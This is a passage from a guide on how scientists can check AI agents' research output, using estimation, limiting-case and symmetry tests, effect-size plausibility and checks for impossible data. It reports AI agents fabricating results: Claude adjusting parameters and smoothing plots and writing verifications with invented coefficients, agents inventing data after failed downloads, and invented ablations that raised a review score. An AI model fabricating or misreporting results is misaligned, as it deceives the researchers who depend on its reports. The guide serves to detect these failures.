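A rough estimate would have exposed all of these errors except the wrong sign, which students could catch just by knowing that two negatives make a positive. For the division, 6,000 ÷ 12 is 500 and 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, so the answer must be between them, which rules out even 648. Yet 101 of 109 students showed no suspicion of it. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it.

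In all three studies, students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious, though they used the calculator just as much as the others. With the prize, suspicion rose on the division and fell slightly on the subtraction, and a statistical model of both showed no reliable change from Study 2. This is weak evidence that motivation doesn't matter, because the prize was a chance at one of twelve $5 gift cards, worth about 50 cents per participant, and LaCour and colleagues compared separate groups of students instead of assigning the prize at random.

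Scientists are presumably more numerate than these students, and they have more reason to distrust an AI agent than a calculator, which almost never gets arithmetic wrong. But they can seldom bracket a research result as tightly as 500 to 600. Some students who doubted an answer typed the problem in again and got the same wrong answer, a habit that would serve scientists badly.

Putting the problem in concrete terms helped students notice the larger errors. Half the students saw "1,994 minus 1,942", while the other half read that their grandmother was born in 1942 and had to say how old she was in 1994. The wording made no detectable difference when the calculator showed 60, but when it showed 114, students were much more likely to object if the problem was about their grandmother. When LaCour and colleagues combined the studies, the larger error did not significantly raise suspicion without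 the concrete wording. Scientists can make an agent's totals concrete by dividing them into amounts they can picture. In the hospital example, 60 million tubes of blood from about 100,000 patients comes to 600 tubes per patient, during a stay of perhaps five days.

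## Testing a formula against limits, symmetries and conservation laws

Trying a formula on a simple case with a known answer can expose errors that unit checks and rough estimates miss. Hofmann and colleagues distinguish special cases, where one substitutes a particular value, such as an angle of 90° or two equal masses, from limiting cases, where a quantity approaches a value that the system never reaches, such as infinite time.

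A symmetry test makes a change that should either alter the answer in a known way or leave it the same, and checks that it does. If an agent compares a treated group with a control group, swapping the labels should reverse the sign of the difference between them and leave its size unchanged. A conservation test checks that the total of a quantity that can't appear or disappear stays constant. In a simple epidemic model without births, deaths or travel, for example, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people must add up to the same total every day.

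These tests take more knowledge than a unit check, because the checker has to know the expected answer independently of the formula. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with a block that slides down a ramp with acceleration g(sin α − μ cos α), where α is the angle of the ramp and μ the coefficient of friction. Nobody knows in advance what the acceleration should be at 27°, but at 90° the block no longer presses on the ramp, so there is no friction and the block must fall freely with acceleration g, which is what the formula gives.

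Eichenlaub and Redish, in *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018), describe how students typically test a formula against a limit. They derive an expression, pick an extreme case and work out intuitively how the system behaves there. As with rough estimates, it's safer to do the intuitive step before seeing an agent's formula.

### Two masses over a pulley

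A string runs over a pulley and has a mass at each end, m₁ and m₂. If the string and pulley weigh nothing and there is no friction, the acceleration is

$$a = g\,\frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1+m_2}$$

where a positive value means that m₁ goes down. Equal masses balance, so a should be zero, and it is. If m₂ shrinks to zero, m₁ has nothing to lift and should fall freely, and the formula gives g. Exchanging the two masses is the same as looking at the apparatus from behind, so a should keep its size and reverse its sign. It does, because the exchange reverses the numerator and leaves the denominator alone.

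Now suppose an agent had squared all the masses and reported g(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²). The units are still right. Equal masses still give zero, an m₂ of zero still gives g, and exchanging the masses still reverses the sign. But the formula is wrong for every pair of unequal masses:

| m₁/m₂ | Correct a/g | Wrong a/g | Wrong ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 1.80 |
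| 10 | 0.818 | 0.980 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.9998 | 1.02 |

The error is largest when the masses are nearly equal, and one can find it there without knowing the correct formula. Suppose both masses are close to m. The force that drives the motion is the difference between the two weights, (m₁ − m₂)g, and it accelerates both masses, a total of about 2m. So a must be about g(m₁ − m₂)/(2m). The wrong formula gives twice that, g(m₁ − m₂)/m.

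The three tests are weaker than they look because they overlap. If exchanging the masses reverses the sign of a, a must equal its own negative when the masses are equal, so it must be zero. The test with equal masses therefore adds nothing to the exchange test. Letting m₁ go to zero instead of m₂ would add nothing either. The formula would still pass all three tests with cubes or any other positive power n in place of the squares, but for nearly equal masses its value for a would be too large by a factor of n.

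A limit is a good test if a plausible wrong formula would give a different answer. As an example of a bad limit, Hofmann and colleagues let gravity become infinite in the formula for an object falling through a fluid. The terminal velocity also becomes infinite, which is correct, but many wrong formulas would give the same result.

It often helps to check how a formula approaches a limit as well as the value it reaches. When m₂ is very small, the string has to hold m₂ up and also accelerate it upwards at nearly g, so it pulls with a force of about 2m₂g. This pull reduces m₁'s acceleration, so a should be about g(1 − 2m₂/m₁). If m₂ is 1% of m₁, the acceleration should be about 2% below g. The wrong formula puts it only 0.02% below.

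### Adding up the energy

The wrong formula violates conservation of energy whenever the two masses are unequal. If m₁ is 2 kg, m₂ is 1 kg and the heavier mass falls one metre from rest, gravity supplies (2 − 1) × 9.8 × 1 = 9.8 joules. The wrong formula gives an acceleration of 0.6g, or 5.9 m/s², so the square of the speed after one metre is 2 × 5.9 × 1 = 11.8 m²/s². The kinetic energy is then ½ × 3 × 11.8, or nearly 18 joules, almost twice what gravity supplied. The correct formula gives 9.8 joules.

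This test is unusually strong because the two masses can move in only one way, so the energy balance fixes the acceleration. It amounts to deriving the formula a second time. Most systems can move in more ways. When one billiard ball hits another, the direction in which the first ball moves off depends on how squarely it hits, so a wrong prediction of that direction can still satisfy conservation of energy and momentum.

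All these tests also depend on the assumptions of the person who makes them. Elizabeth Gire, a physicist at Oregon State University, teaches how to evaluate answers by using a version of the problem in which the pulley has mass. If the pulley is a solid disc of mass M, the denominator becomes m₁ + m₂ + M/2. For masses of 1.1 and 1.0 kg and a pulley of 1 kg, the simple formula gives an acceleration 24% too large, though it passes every test above. The correct formula no longer gives g when m₂ is zero, because m₁ still has to turn the pulley, so someone who expected free fall would wrongly suspect an error.

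Setting M to zero in the new formula gives back the old one. Most new results in physics have to agree with an older, simpler result in some limit, so someone who knows the older work can nearly always run this kind of test.

### Choosing a case that reveals something

*Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (Kuo, Hull and colleagues, 2019) cites research by John Clement in which experts justified formal mathematics with limiting cases, symmetry and analogies. The 31 physicists in the survey by Hofmann and colleagues rated limiting cases as much harder for students than dimensional analysis (0.51 versus 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1).

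The main difficulty in testing a formula against a limiting case is choosing the case. In 2023 White, Sikorski, Landay and Ahmed published a study of limiting cases in a course on electricity and magnetism. According to Hofmann and colleagues' summary of the study, picking an informative case is hard and takes practice because one has to consider the physical situation as well as the formula. White and colleagues argue that the lack of a fixed procedure lets physicists adapt the method to new problems.

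Many students have never learned the method. Lenz, in *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis*, interviewed eleven students in their first term of university physics and gave them a problem designed to invite such a check. None made one. When they were later asked whether they knew what a limiting or special case was, nine had no recollection of it and two thought it sounded familiar. Six were taking a course that prompted them to reflect on their homework, so general prompts of this kind were apparently not enough. More advanced students do better, but *Student reasoning about whether a solution is "sensible"* (2018) reports that they too adopt limiting cases less readily than unit checks.

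The test with nearly equal masses also requires a technique, Taylor expansion, to expand the formula in the small difference between the masses. Flynn and White Brahmia (2026), in *Exploring aspects of student facility with Taylor series*, interviewed students about an electric dipole, a pair of equal and opposite charges. Far from the pair, the effects of the two charges nearly cancel, and the answer is the small remainder. Many students could carry out the expansion but missed the signs that the problem needed one, and they often struggled to choose the point to expand around. An AI system can easily do the algebra, but the person has to recognize that the problem needs an expansion.

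How an agent reports its result also affects whether these tests are possible. In *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses*, Redish notes that students tend to insert numbers into an equation as soon as they know them, while physicists are willing to treat even a constant, such as a mass, as something they can vary. An acceleration reported only as 3.27 m/s² can't be taken to a limit, so it is worth asking an agent for the formula in symbols, or at least for a script that accepts other values.

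### An expert checks Claude's calculation

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, gives an unusually detailed account of such checks on an AI system's work. In March 2026 he described supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He limited himself to text prompts and didn't edit files or paste in his own calculations.

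The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to repair the prediction there. Schwartz compares the task to a project for a second-year graduate student. He chose it partly because he was confident he could do it himself.

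Within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft with plausible equations and plots that looked as expected. Schwartz found the following errors when he read that draft and worked through the later ones:

| What Claude had done | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Adjusted parameters to make plots agree, instead of finding the error | Schwartz questioned a term, ln 3, that seemed off |
| Dropped part of an uncertainty band and smoothed the curve | The plot looked too good |
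| Copied the central formula from a different physical system | Hours of checking by Schwartz |
| Asserted without derivation how low-energy radiation changes C | An instruction to start again from scratch |
| Simplified a formula in the code to match other examples | Hours of debugging |
| Wrote "verifications" with invented coefficients | Schwartz saw that the coefficients weren't in the paper |
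| Used a formula for three particles where the derivation needed the general one | A section-by-section reading |
| Failed to deal with a stray log(4π) | Schwartz's own review, after two other models had also missed it |

The copied formula was the most serious error, because all the later results depended on it. It looked so natural that Schwartz didn't notice the problem right away either. Finding it took him hours, but a short prompt was enough to fix it. He told Claude which part was wrong and to derive that part from first principles, and Claude did so correctly.

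The uncertainty band shows why a good-looking plot is poor evidence. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one of them was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. By then Schwartz had repeatedly asked Claude to look for mistakes, until it reported that it could find no more, but the central formula was still wrong.

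One of the errors passed a limiting-case test, which is weak evidence when a formula has been built to satisfy the limit. The program was supposed to multiply out a complicated correction, but Claude had reduced this to an older result times a single factor. When the factor was 1, the program returned the older result, so it seemed to have the right limit. When pressed, Claude admitted that this agreement was trivial and that the formula did not represent the actual physics.

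The field's standard cross-checks worked much better. One is a symmetry test called renormalization group invariance. The calculation introduces an arbitrary energy scale with no physical meaning, so the prediction must not depend on it, apart from small effects of the approximation. Another tests a limiting case by expanding the final formula in powers of the force's strength and comparing the first terms with a direct calculation. Schwartz reports that each check revealed errors in the equations or the code.

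Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to make, but even a curt instruction was enough, and Claude finished a check in about five minutes. He thinks a student who didn't know the check might need two weeks. This suggests that experts now spend their time mainly on choosing tests and judging the results. The checks did not replace close reading, since Schwartz found some of the errors in the table only by going through the work line by line.

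The log(4π) is a good example. Calculations of this kind produce infinities, and a convention called MS-bar specifies which constants to remove along with them, including log(4π). Schwartz had Claude write out every step and asked GPT and Gemini to check the work. He found agreement among the three models to be a good sign, but in this case none of them applied the convention correctly.

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so even this much checking took far less time than doing the work would have. But he was capable of doing the calculation himself, and his account doesn't show how many of the errors a less experienced physicist would have caught. It also leaves out any errors he missed.

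Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger models. By March 2026 Schwartz was using language models for all his research and usually ran four or five projects at once. The agents in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment managed without scientific ideas from people, so current models can probably choose many of the standard checks themselves. But neither account measures how often models choose the checks that matter.

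### Predictions that come without a formula

Many machine-learning models return a prediction without a formula that a person could test in a limit, but the prediction must still obey the laws of physics. Chemists, for instance, use such models to predict how a ligand (a small molecule, such as a drug) sits in a protein. They usually count a prediction as a success if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their measured positions. Such a prediction can still contain a bond of impossible length, or ligand atoms that overlap with protein atoms.

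In 2023 Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane released PoseBusters, a program that tests for such faults. They used it to compare five deep-learning methods with two conventional docking programs, which search for a good fit using explicit scoring formulas. The best deep-learning method looked competitive on a familiar set of test cases when judged by distance alone. When predictions also had to be physically possible, none of the five outperformed the conventional programs.

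Newer co-folding models, which predict the protein and the ligand together, do much better on these tests. The best known is AlphaFold 3, though its developers reported in 2024 that it still gave the wrong handedness for about 4% of the ligands in the PoseBusters set. A prediction that passes is physically possible, but the ligand may still bind somewhere else or not at all.

In 2025, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran a test closer to a limiting case. They took an enzyme that binds the molecule ATP and changed its sequence on the computer to remove the side chains that help hold ATP in the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models still put ATP in much the same position. When the researchers instead lined the pocket with bulky side chains, which should leave little room for ATP, the models still tended to put it there, sometimes with overlapping atoms. The models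 had probably learned where ATP sits in similar proteins and repeated the pattern.

Running PoseBusters takes little expertise, but designing an altered protein with a predictable answer takes a chemist, and even then the answer may be less certain than it looks. Removing the side chains is a weaker test than crowding the pocket, because part of ATP also bonds to the protein's backbone, which the removal leaves in place. A prediction that still puts ATP in the crowded pocket is harder to defend, since two atoms can't occupy the same space.

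## Judging whether a reported effect is too large

Most results in medicine, psychology and economics are differences between groups or associations between variables, not formulas that someone could test in a limiting case. No law of physics limits how large these effects can be, but people learn rough limits from experience, and someone who knows them can often spot an implausible result in minutes.

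The number to check is the effect size, which measures how large a difference or association is. A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a result at least as extreme. In a big enough dataset, even a trivial difference has a tiny p-value, so if an agent reports only "p < 0.001", readers can't tell how large the effect is.

### Putting results on one scale

An effect in its own units, such as six centimetres, is easy to judge if the reader knows the scale. Few people know what three points on an unfamiliar depression questionnaire mean. Cohen's d solves this by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation within the groups. Most other measures convert to it, at least approximately:

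| What the agent reports | How to get d | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two averages | Difference ÷ standard deviation | 13 cm with a standard deviation of 6.5 cm: d = 2 |
| A t statistic for groups of n₁ and n₂ | t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) | t = 3 with 50 per group: d = 0.6 |
| A correlation r | 2r/√(1 − r²) | r = 0.6: d = 1.5 |
| An odds ratio (one group's odds of an outcome divided by the other's) | Natural logarithm ÷ 1.81 | Odds ratio 35: d = 1.96 |
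| The chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other | √2 × the matching point on the normal curve | 92%: d = 2 |

The conversion can itself expose an error. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment that hid some positive posts from users and counted the negative words they then wrote. Lakens, in *Effect Sizes*, a textbook chapter, quotes the result as t = 2.71 and d = 0.001, for about 310,000 people. But the formula in the table gives at least 2 × 2.71/√310,000, or 0.01, however the researchers divided the sample. The other three effects in the same passage agree with the formula, so the printed 0.001 is probably a slip. (Nobody would notice an effect of 0.01 either.)

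The next step is to compare d with well-established effects. According to Lakens, the median effect in psychology's meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) is 0.43. One effect of about this size is that people work less hard in a group than alone. A random person working in a group makes less effort than a random person working alone 62% of the time. The height difference between young Dutch men and women is about d = 2, and a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time.

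The same scale works for predictive models. Suppose an agent trains a model on questionnaires to predict which patients will relapse within a year, and reports an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who relapsed above a random one who didn't, so 0.99 corresponds to d = 3.3. The questionnaires would have to separate the two groups far better than height separates Dutch men from Dutch women. Data leakage (information from the test data reaching the model before the test) is a much more likely explanation. Perhaps one column came from a form that staff filled in after the relapse.

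A reported effect has to be compared with effects measured at the same level. A large correlation between cities is compatible with a tiny one between people, because averaging over a whole city removes most of the variation between individuals. Lakens also ridicules a correlation of 0.54 between country music on the radio and suicide among white people, remarking that a Dolly Parton concert should then have ended in mass suicide. That study compared metropolitan areas, so rejecting its result on these grounds alone could be a false alarm.

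### What size to expect

Published effects are a biased yardstick, because journals prefer significant results. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest starting from individuals instead. Suppose a tutoring programme could plausibly raise the test score of a student for whom it works as intended by 0.4 standard deviations. Real effects will range from about zero to 0.4, so take 0.2 as the average. Then allow for students on whom the programme has no effect at all, for example because they don't pay attention. If they are half the total, the average effect is 0.1:

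$$\text{average effect} \approx (1 - p_{\text{null}}) \times 0.5X$$

X is the plausible effect when all goes well, and p_null is the share of people whom the treatment doesn't affect. With the default share of 50%, the formula divides X by 4. In marketing, where about 90% of people ignore a promotion, it divides X by 20. These defaults are conventions, and Gelman and colleagues tried variations of the procedure on only three researchers. Still, if an agent reports an average effect of 0.5 for the tutoring, that would mean the whole group gained more on average than the programme's best case.

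### Why significant results exaggerate

Suppose the true average effect of tutoring is 0.1, and an agent compares 200 students who had tutoring with 200 who didn't. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about √(2/200) = 0.1. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 0.2. So any significant estimate from this study is at least about twice the size of the true effect.

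In 2014 Gelman and the statistician John Carlin drew attention to two errors that follow from this. A magnitude error is the factor by which significant estimates exaggerate on average, and a sign error is a significant estimate that points the wrong way. For a true effect of 0.1 and normally distributed estimates, they work out as follows:

| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of significance | Average exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
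|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 200 | 0.20 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 800 | 0.10 | 52% | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 1,600 | 0.07 | 81% | 1.1 times | Almost none |

A large effect from a small study is less impressive than it looks, because a small effect could not have reached statistical significance in that study. Replications fit this pattern. In a large 2015 project in psychology, the original effects were on average twice as large as the replication effects.

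An agent can exaggerate an effect further by trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking result. It can vary the outcome, the subgroup, the control variables and the treatment of outliers. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and each group has 200 people, one analysis has a 17% chance of a statistically significant result. With 20 independent estimates, the chance of at least one such result would be 98%, and the largest estimate would average 0.29, nearly three times the true effect. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real inflation is smaller. If the estimates correlate at 0.8, the largest averages about 0.18.

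People have long done this too, but an agent can do it in minutes, and the finished paper may not mention the discarded versions. It helps to commit to the main analysis before the agent sees the outcomes, and to log everything it runs. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) similarly advises people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot to register their prediction publicly before running the experiment, and to choose the simplest analysis they expect to work.

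### The hungry judges

A well-known study of parole decisions shows how much can be argued from the size of an effect. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of rulings for the prisoner fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making a series of decisions had depleted the judges' mental resources, and that a break restored them.

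Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argued that no psychological mechanism is strong enough to cut judges' favourable rulings from 65% to 5%. That drop is an odds ratio of 35, or d = 1.96, about the same as the height difference between Dutch men and women. The few psychological findings of nearly that size are close to tautologies, for example that a jury's verdict tends to be the one most jurors favoured at the start (d = 1.62). Lakens wrote that if a few hours without food impaired people that much, schools would not teach before lunch and driving at that hour would be illegal.

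Lakens's claim that people would already know about an effect of this size is weaker than it seems. When Danziger and colleagues described the pattern to 16 parole board members, none of them recognized it, and 15 thought the order of cases made no difference. The pattern was in the rulings, whatever its cause, so people who watch such decisions all day can miss it. The figure of 1.96 also depends on the last few cases of long sessions. Danziger and colleagues note that the drop is about 45 percentage points if one plots the first 80% of each session instead of the first 95%. A drop from 65% to 20% corresponds to d = 1.1.

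Even that is far too large for the proposed cause. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, cites a meta-analysis that puts the effect of mental depletion between −0.10 and 0.25, and a replication by 23 laboratories that found 0.04. (Depletion on a real bench might be stronger than in a laboratory, as Glöckner concedes.)

Glöckner then showed that a judge who is never tired or biased could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who wants to stop on time might avoid starting a case that looks long. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases in Glöckner's simulation would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favourable, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The postponed case opens the next session, which raises the rate of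 favourable rulings there.

This explanation is incomplete. The simulated sessions began at about 45% favourable, whereas the real ones began at about 65%, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. When the simulated judges also lacked that knowledge, the drop shrank to about 15 points, and it appeared only because the analysis discarded the last 5% of each session. Another explanation is that prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remains after accounting for lawyers, but according to Glöckner they didn't report whether it stays as large. Glöckner couldn't get the data to check.

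The size of the effect was a good reason to doubt the hunger story and look for a problem in the order of the cases, but it couldn't show what the problem was. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) found that writers on AI in law still cite the hungry judges as a reason to use automated decision aids.

### Measuring the largest possible effect

Comparison with earlier findings doesn't work well if a measure is new or the field disagrees about what is normal. In 2021 the psychologist Joseph Hilgard proposed measuring the largest plausible effect with a maximal positive control, an extra experiment with a manipulation so blunt that it should move the measure about as far as anything could. If the outcome is a questionnaire about hostile thoughts, for instance, researchers could tell half the participants to answer as a violent person would. A subtler manipulation should not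 have a larger effect than this instruction.

Hilgard applied this to a 2013 study in which people played violent or non-violent video games for 20 minutes a day. The reported difference in hostility was about 3.5 standard deviations by the third day. Hilgard's much stronger manipulation produced an effect half as large.

Bushman, Hasan and Bègue (2022) defended their original study in *Applied to video game violence, maximal positive controls*. They objected that Hilgard's participants were mostly women and only watched about two minutes of gameplay, in one session. They also expected the effects of play to accumulate over the three days. Hilgard (2022) replied in *Still too good to be true* that longer studies show no accumulation on this scale, and that the same group had also reported implausibly large effects from single sessions.

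Hilgard's argument seems stronger. A positive control has to be stronger than the original experiment, but it doesn't have to imitate it. The difference in participants is a more serious objection, because d grows when people in a group resemble each other more. But this would double d only if the original participants varied half as much as Hilgard's. Bushman and colleagues are right that an exact replication would be a better test, though it takes more work.

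Some upper limits on effect sizes can be calculated without an experiment. Van Tilburg and van Tilburg (2023) point out in *Impossible hypotheses and effect size limits* that known correlations restrict unknown ones. Suppose two depression questionnaires correlate at 0.9, and screen time correlates at 0.1 with the first. Screen time's correlation with the second can then be at most 0.9 × 0.1 + √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.1²)) = 0.52. If an agent reports 0.6 for the same people, at least one of the three correlations is wrong.

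### How well people and models predict results

These judgments depend on a sense of what is normal, and researchers have one. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the effects across all 21 averaged about half their original size. Researchers who had bet on the outcomes in prediction markets beforehand were good at telling which studies would replicate, with a correlation of 0.84 between market prices and results.

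Lay people do worse, but better than chance. In a 2020 study by Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, lay people predicted replication correctly 59% of the time from a plain description of the original study, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong its evidence was.

AI models had caught up with experts on some such tasks by 2024. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues asked models and neuroscientists to choose between a real abstract and a version with altered results. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Luke Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, but tended to be too large. That is a serious flaw when judging an effect's size, because predictions can rank effects perfectly and still all be twice too high. Current models are much stronger, but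 they also learn from a literature in which effects are exaggerated. A model's forecast is therefore more useful for deciding which of an agent's findings to examine first than for estimating how large an effect should be.

### When the surprising result is true

A reader who distrusts every surprising result will also reject real discoveries. Schaller (2016) warns that false negatives hold back science and notes that large samples aren't feasible for some questions.

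Rejecting a large effect that was real has cost lives. In 1846, 11.4% of the mothers in the First Clinic of Vienna's maternity hospital died, many of them after examination by doctors and students who came straight from autopsies. In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had the staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 1.3% of the mothers died. The drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 10, or d = 1.3, three times the median effect in psychology. Semmelweis had no germ theory to explain the drop, and many leading physicians rejected his conclusion for years.

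The checks in this section would not have justified them. Each year's figure came from more than 3,500 births, so the drop was about 19 standard errors and chance could not have exaggerated it much. The hospital also had something like a positive control. In its Second Clinic, where midwives worked and did no autopsies, the death rate in 1846 was 2.8%, so a rate that low was possible. The physicians found the proposed cause hard to believe, rather than the size of the drop.

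A low prior (the probability one gives a claim before seeing the new data) should determine how much evidence to demand, not what to conclude. To make this point, the epidemiologist Maya Mathur notes that the same effect size is much less credible for psychic powers than for video games, because psychic powers were so unlikely to begin with. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a significant result if a claim is true, and 5% if it is false. Each significant result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. One such result raises a claim that starts at 50% to 94%, but raises one that starts at 1% to only 14%. Two successful independent replications would raise the second claim to 72% and then 98%.

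The tutoring study had a 17% chance of detecting a real effect, so a significant result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 3.4, which raises the probability of the unlikely claim from 1% to about 3%. A small study can hardly ever make a surprising claim probable, even when the claim is true.

The objection still partly holds, because replications help only if someone runs them. If an agent found the effect in one hospital's records, a colleague can test it on another hospital's within days, but a replication that needs ten years of follow-up may go unfunded because the effect has a low prior.

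## Spotting data that could not have come from a real measurement

Invented data can show an effect of ordinary size. AI agents invent data even when nobody has asked them to, often because a step failed and the task still required a result.

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four AI systems their group built for climate and environmental research. When a download failed, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate model output. One run reached a payment page at a data archive and made up the fields it couldn't download. One system published invented climate averages that cited real datasets. The incidents aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often this happens.

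In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models from early 2026 three tasks with empty or badly insufficient data, and ran each model on each task three times. The instructions forbade the agents to stop or report failure. In 36 of the 63 runs, the agent made up data and finished the report, and in 13 of those runs it didn't disclose this. (The paper also says that every model did so on all three tasks, but its own counts contradict this.) Without the rule against stopping or reporting failure, agents made up data in 35 runs but didn't disclose it in only 2, so the rule mainly affected whether they disclosed it.

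Sometimes an agent invents only part of the data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was pooling earlier studies but couldn't read one source's tables because they were images. It assumed a baseline weight gain of about 2,800 grams, calculated the missing averages from that, and reported an effect of −2.55 standard deviations with p = 0.047. The p-value looks precise, but it depends partly on numbers nobody measured.

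Some AI agents respond to criticism by making up results. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer complained that a paper lacked ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The writing agent often made up ablation results, and the paper's review score improved.

People can also ask a model for fake data. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test of 13 models, published in January 2026, in which every model helped with at least some improper requests if the user kept the conversation going.

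### Means that cannot occur

The simplest test needs only a mean and the number of answers averaged. Suppose an agent reports that 25 people rated a treatment in whole numbers from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 25 × 3.47 is 86.75. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so 3.47 is impossible. Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, named this check after the "granularity" of such means. It also rules out some percentages, such as 35% of 12 patients, because 4 patients are 33% and 5 are 42%.

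With 25 answers, only a quarter of all two-decimal means can occur, so a mean picked at random has a 75% chance of failing. With 80 answers the chance is 20%, and with 100 or more it is zero unless the report gives a third decimal. A mean taken over four questions answered by each of 25 people already includes 100 answers.

Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 articles from leading psychology journals. They found at least one impossible mean in 36 of them, and several in 16. It's unlikely that half of these articles contained invented data, so most failures were probably typing errors or unreported missing answers. In the example, 3.47 becomes possible if six people skipped the question, because 66/19 = 3.47. So it makes sense to ask how many people answered each question before suspecting invented data.

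With AI agents, misses are a bigger problem than false alarms. If an agent invents 25 ratings and calculates their mean with code, the mean always passes the test because it is correct for those ratings. The test catches only means that a person or a model wrote down without calculating them. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) similarly notes that these tests were not designed for papers that a language model can write in full, including the tables.

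### Digits, duplicates and scatter

The raw data allow more tests. If a scale shows adults' weights to the nearest 0.1 kg, each final digit should appear about equally often. Among 200 weights, about 40 should end in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 5.7. If 70 do, the excess of 30 is more than five standard deviations.

Real data can fail this test because people and instruments round. Someone who reads blood pressure from a dial may write down mostly multiples of ten, and a device that measures in steps of 0.2 never shows an odd final digit. A random-number generator produces each final digit about equally often, so simulated data usually pass. If blood pressures read by eye had perfectly uniform final digits, that would be suspicious.

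Repeated rows can show that someone copied data. Five measurements with about 50 plausible values each allow roughly 300 million different rows. A file of 1,000 rows contains about 500,000 pairs, so if all rows were equally likely, the chance of even one exact match would be around 0.2%. Real values cluster, which makes matches more common, but dozens of them would still need an explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a faulty merge, as in the blood-tube example. If a file holds only four yes-or-no answers per person, there are just 16 possible rows, so repeats are expected and aren't evidence of copying.

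A lack of outliers is weaker evidence. A sample of 1,000 values from a normal distribution should contain, on average, about 2.7 that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, but 7% of such samples have none. Someone may also have removed the outliers, or the study may have excluded extreme patients from the start. A year-long study with no missed visits or blank fields is probably more suspicious than one without extreme values.

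Noise that is too small can be much stronger evidence if theory sets a minimum. Radioactive decays occur at random, so repeated counts that average 400 should have a standard deviation of about √400 = 20. If 20 such counts have a standard deviation of only 5, it is practically impossible that this happened by chance. But if each "count" is really the average of 16 counts, 5 is the standard deviation theory predicts. A checker has to know how the instrument or the analysis processed the numbers before judging whether the noise is too small.

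### Relations that should be there

Someone who makes up each column of a table separately can get all the averages right and still lose the relations between columns. Patients who score badly on a test before treatment usually score worse than others afterwards, for instance. A reader can often check this without the raw data. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after treatment, and s_d is the standard deviation of the patients' individual changes, the correlation between the two scores is

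$$r = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - s_d^2}{2\,s_1 s_2}$$

Suppose an agent reports that patients' scores had a standard deviation of 10 both before and after, and that the changes in score had a standard deviation of 14. The correlation between the before and after scores is then r = (100 + 100 − 196)/200 = 0.02, so a patient's first score barely predicts the second. With a correlation of 0.7, the changes would have a standard deviation of only 7.7.

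A low correlation can be real if the treatment brings everyone to the same level, if the study admitted only patients with similar scores, or if the test is very noisy. It can also appear when an agent matches the wrong patients while merging two genuine files, which makes the result wrong even though the data are real.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) reports that a language model produced voltage and current readings with realistic-looking noise and a strong positive correlation. It argues that data can match such statistics and still violate the physical law that governs the system. A physicist should therefore not rely on correlation alone, but test whether the data obey the law, for example by checking the shape of the curve.

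### From GPT-4 to newer models

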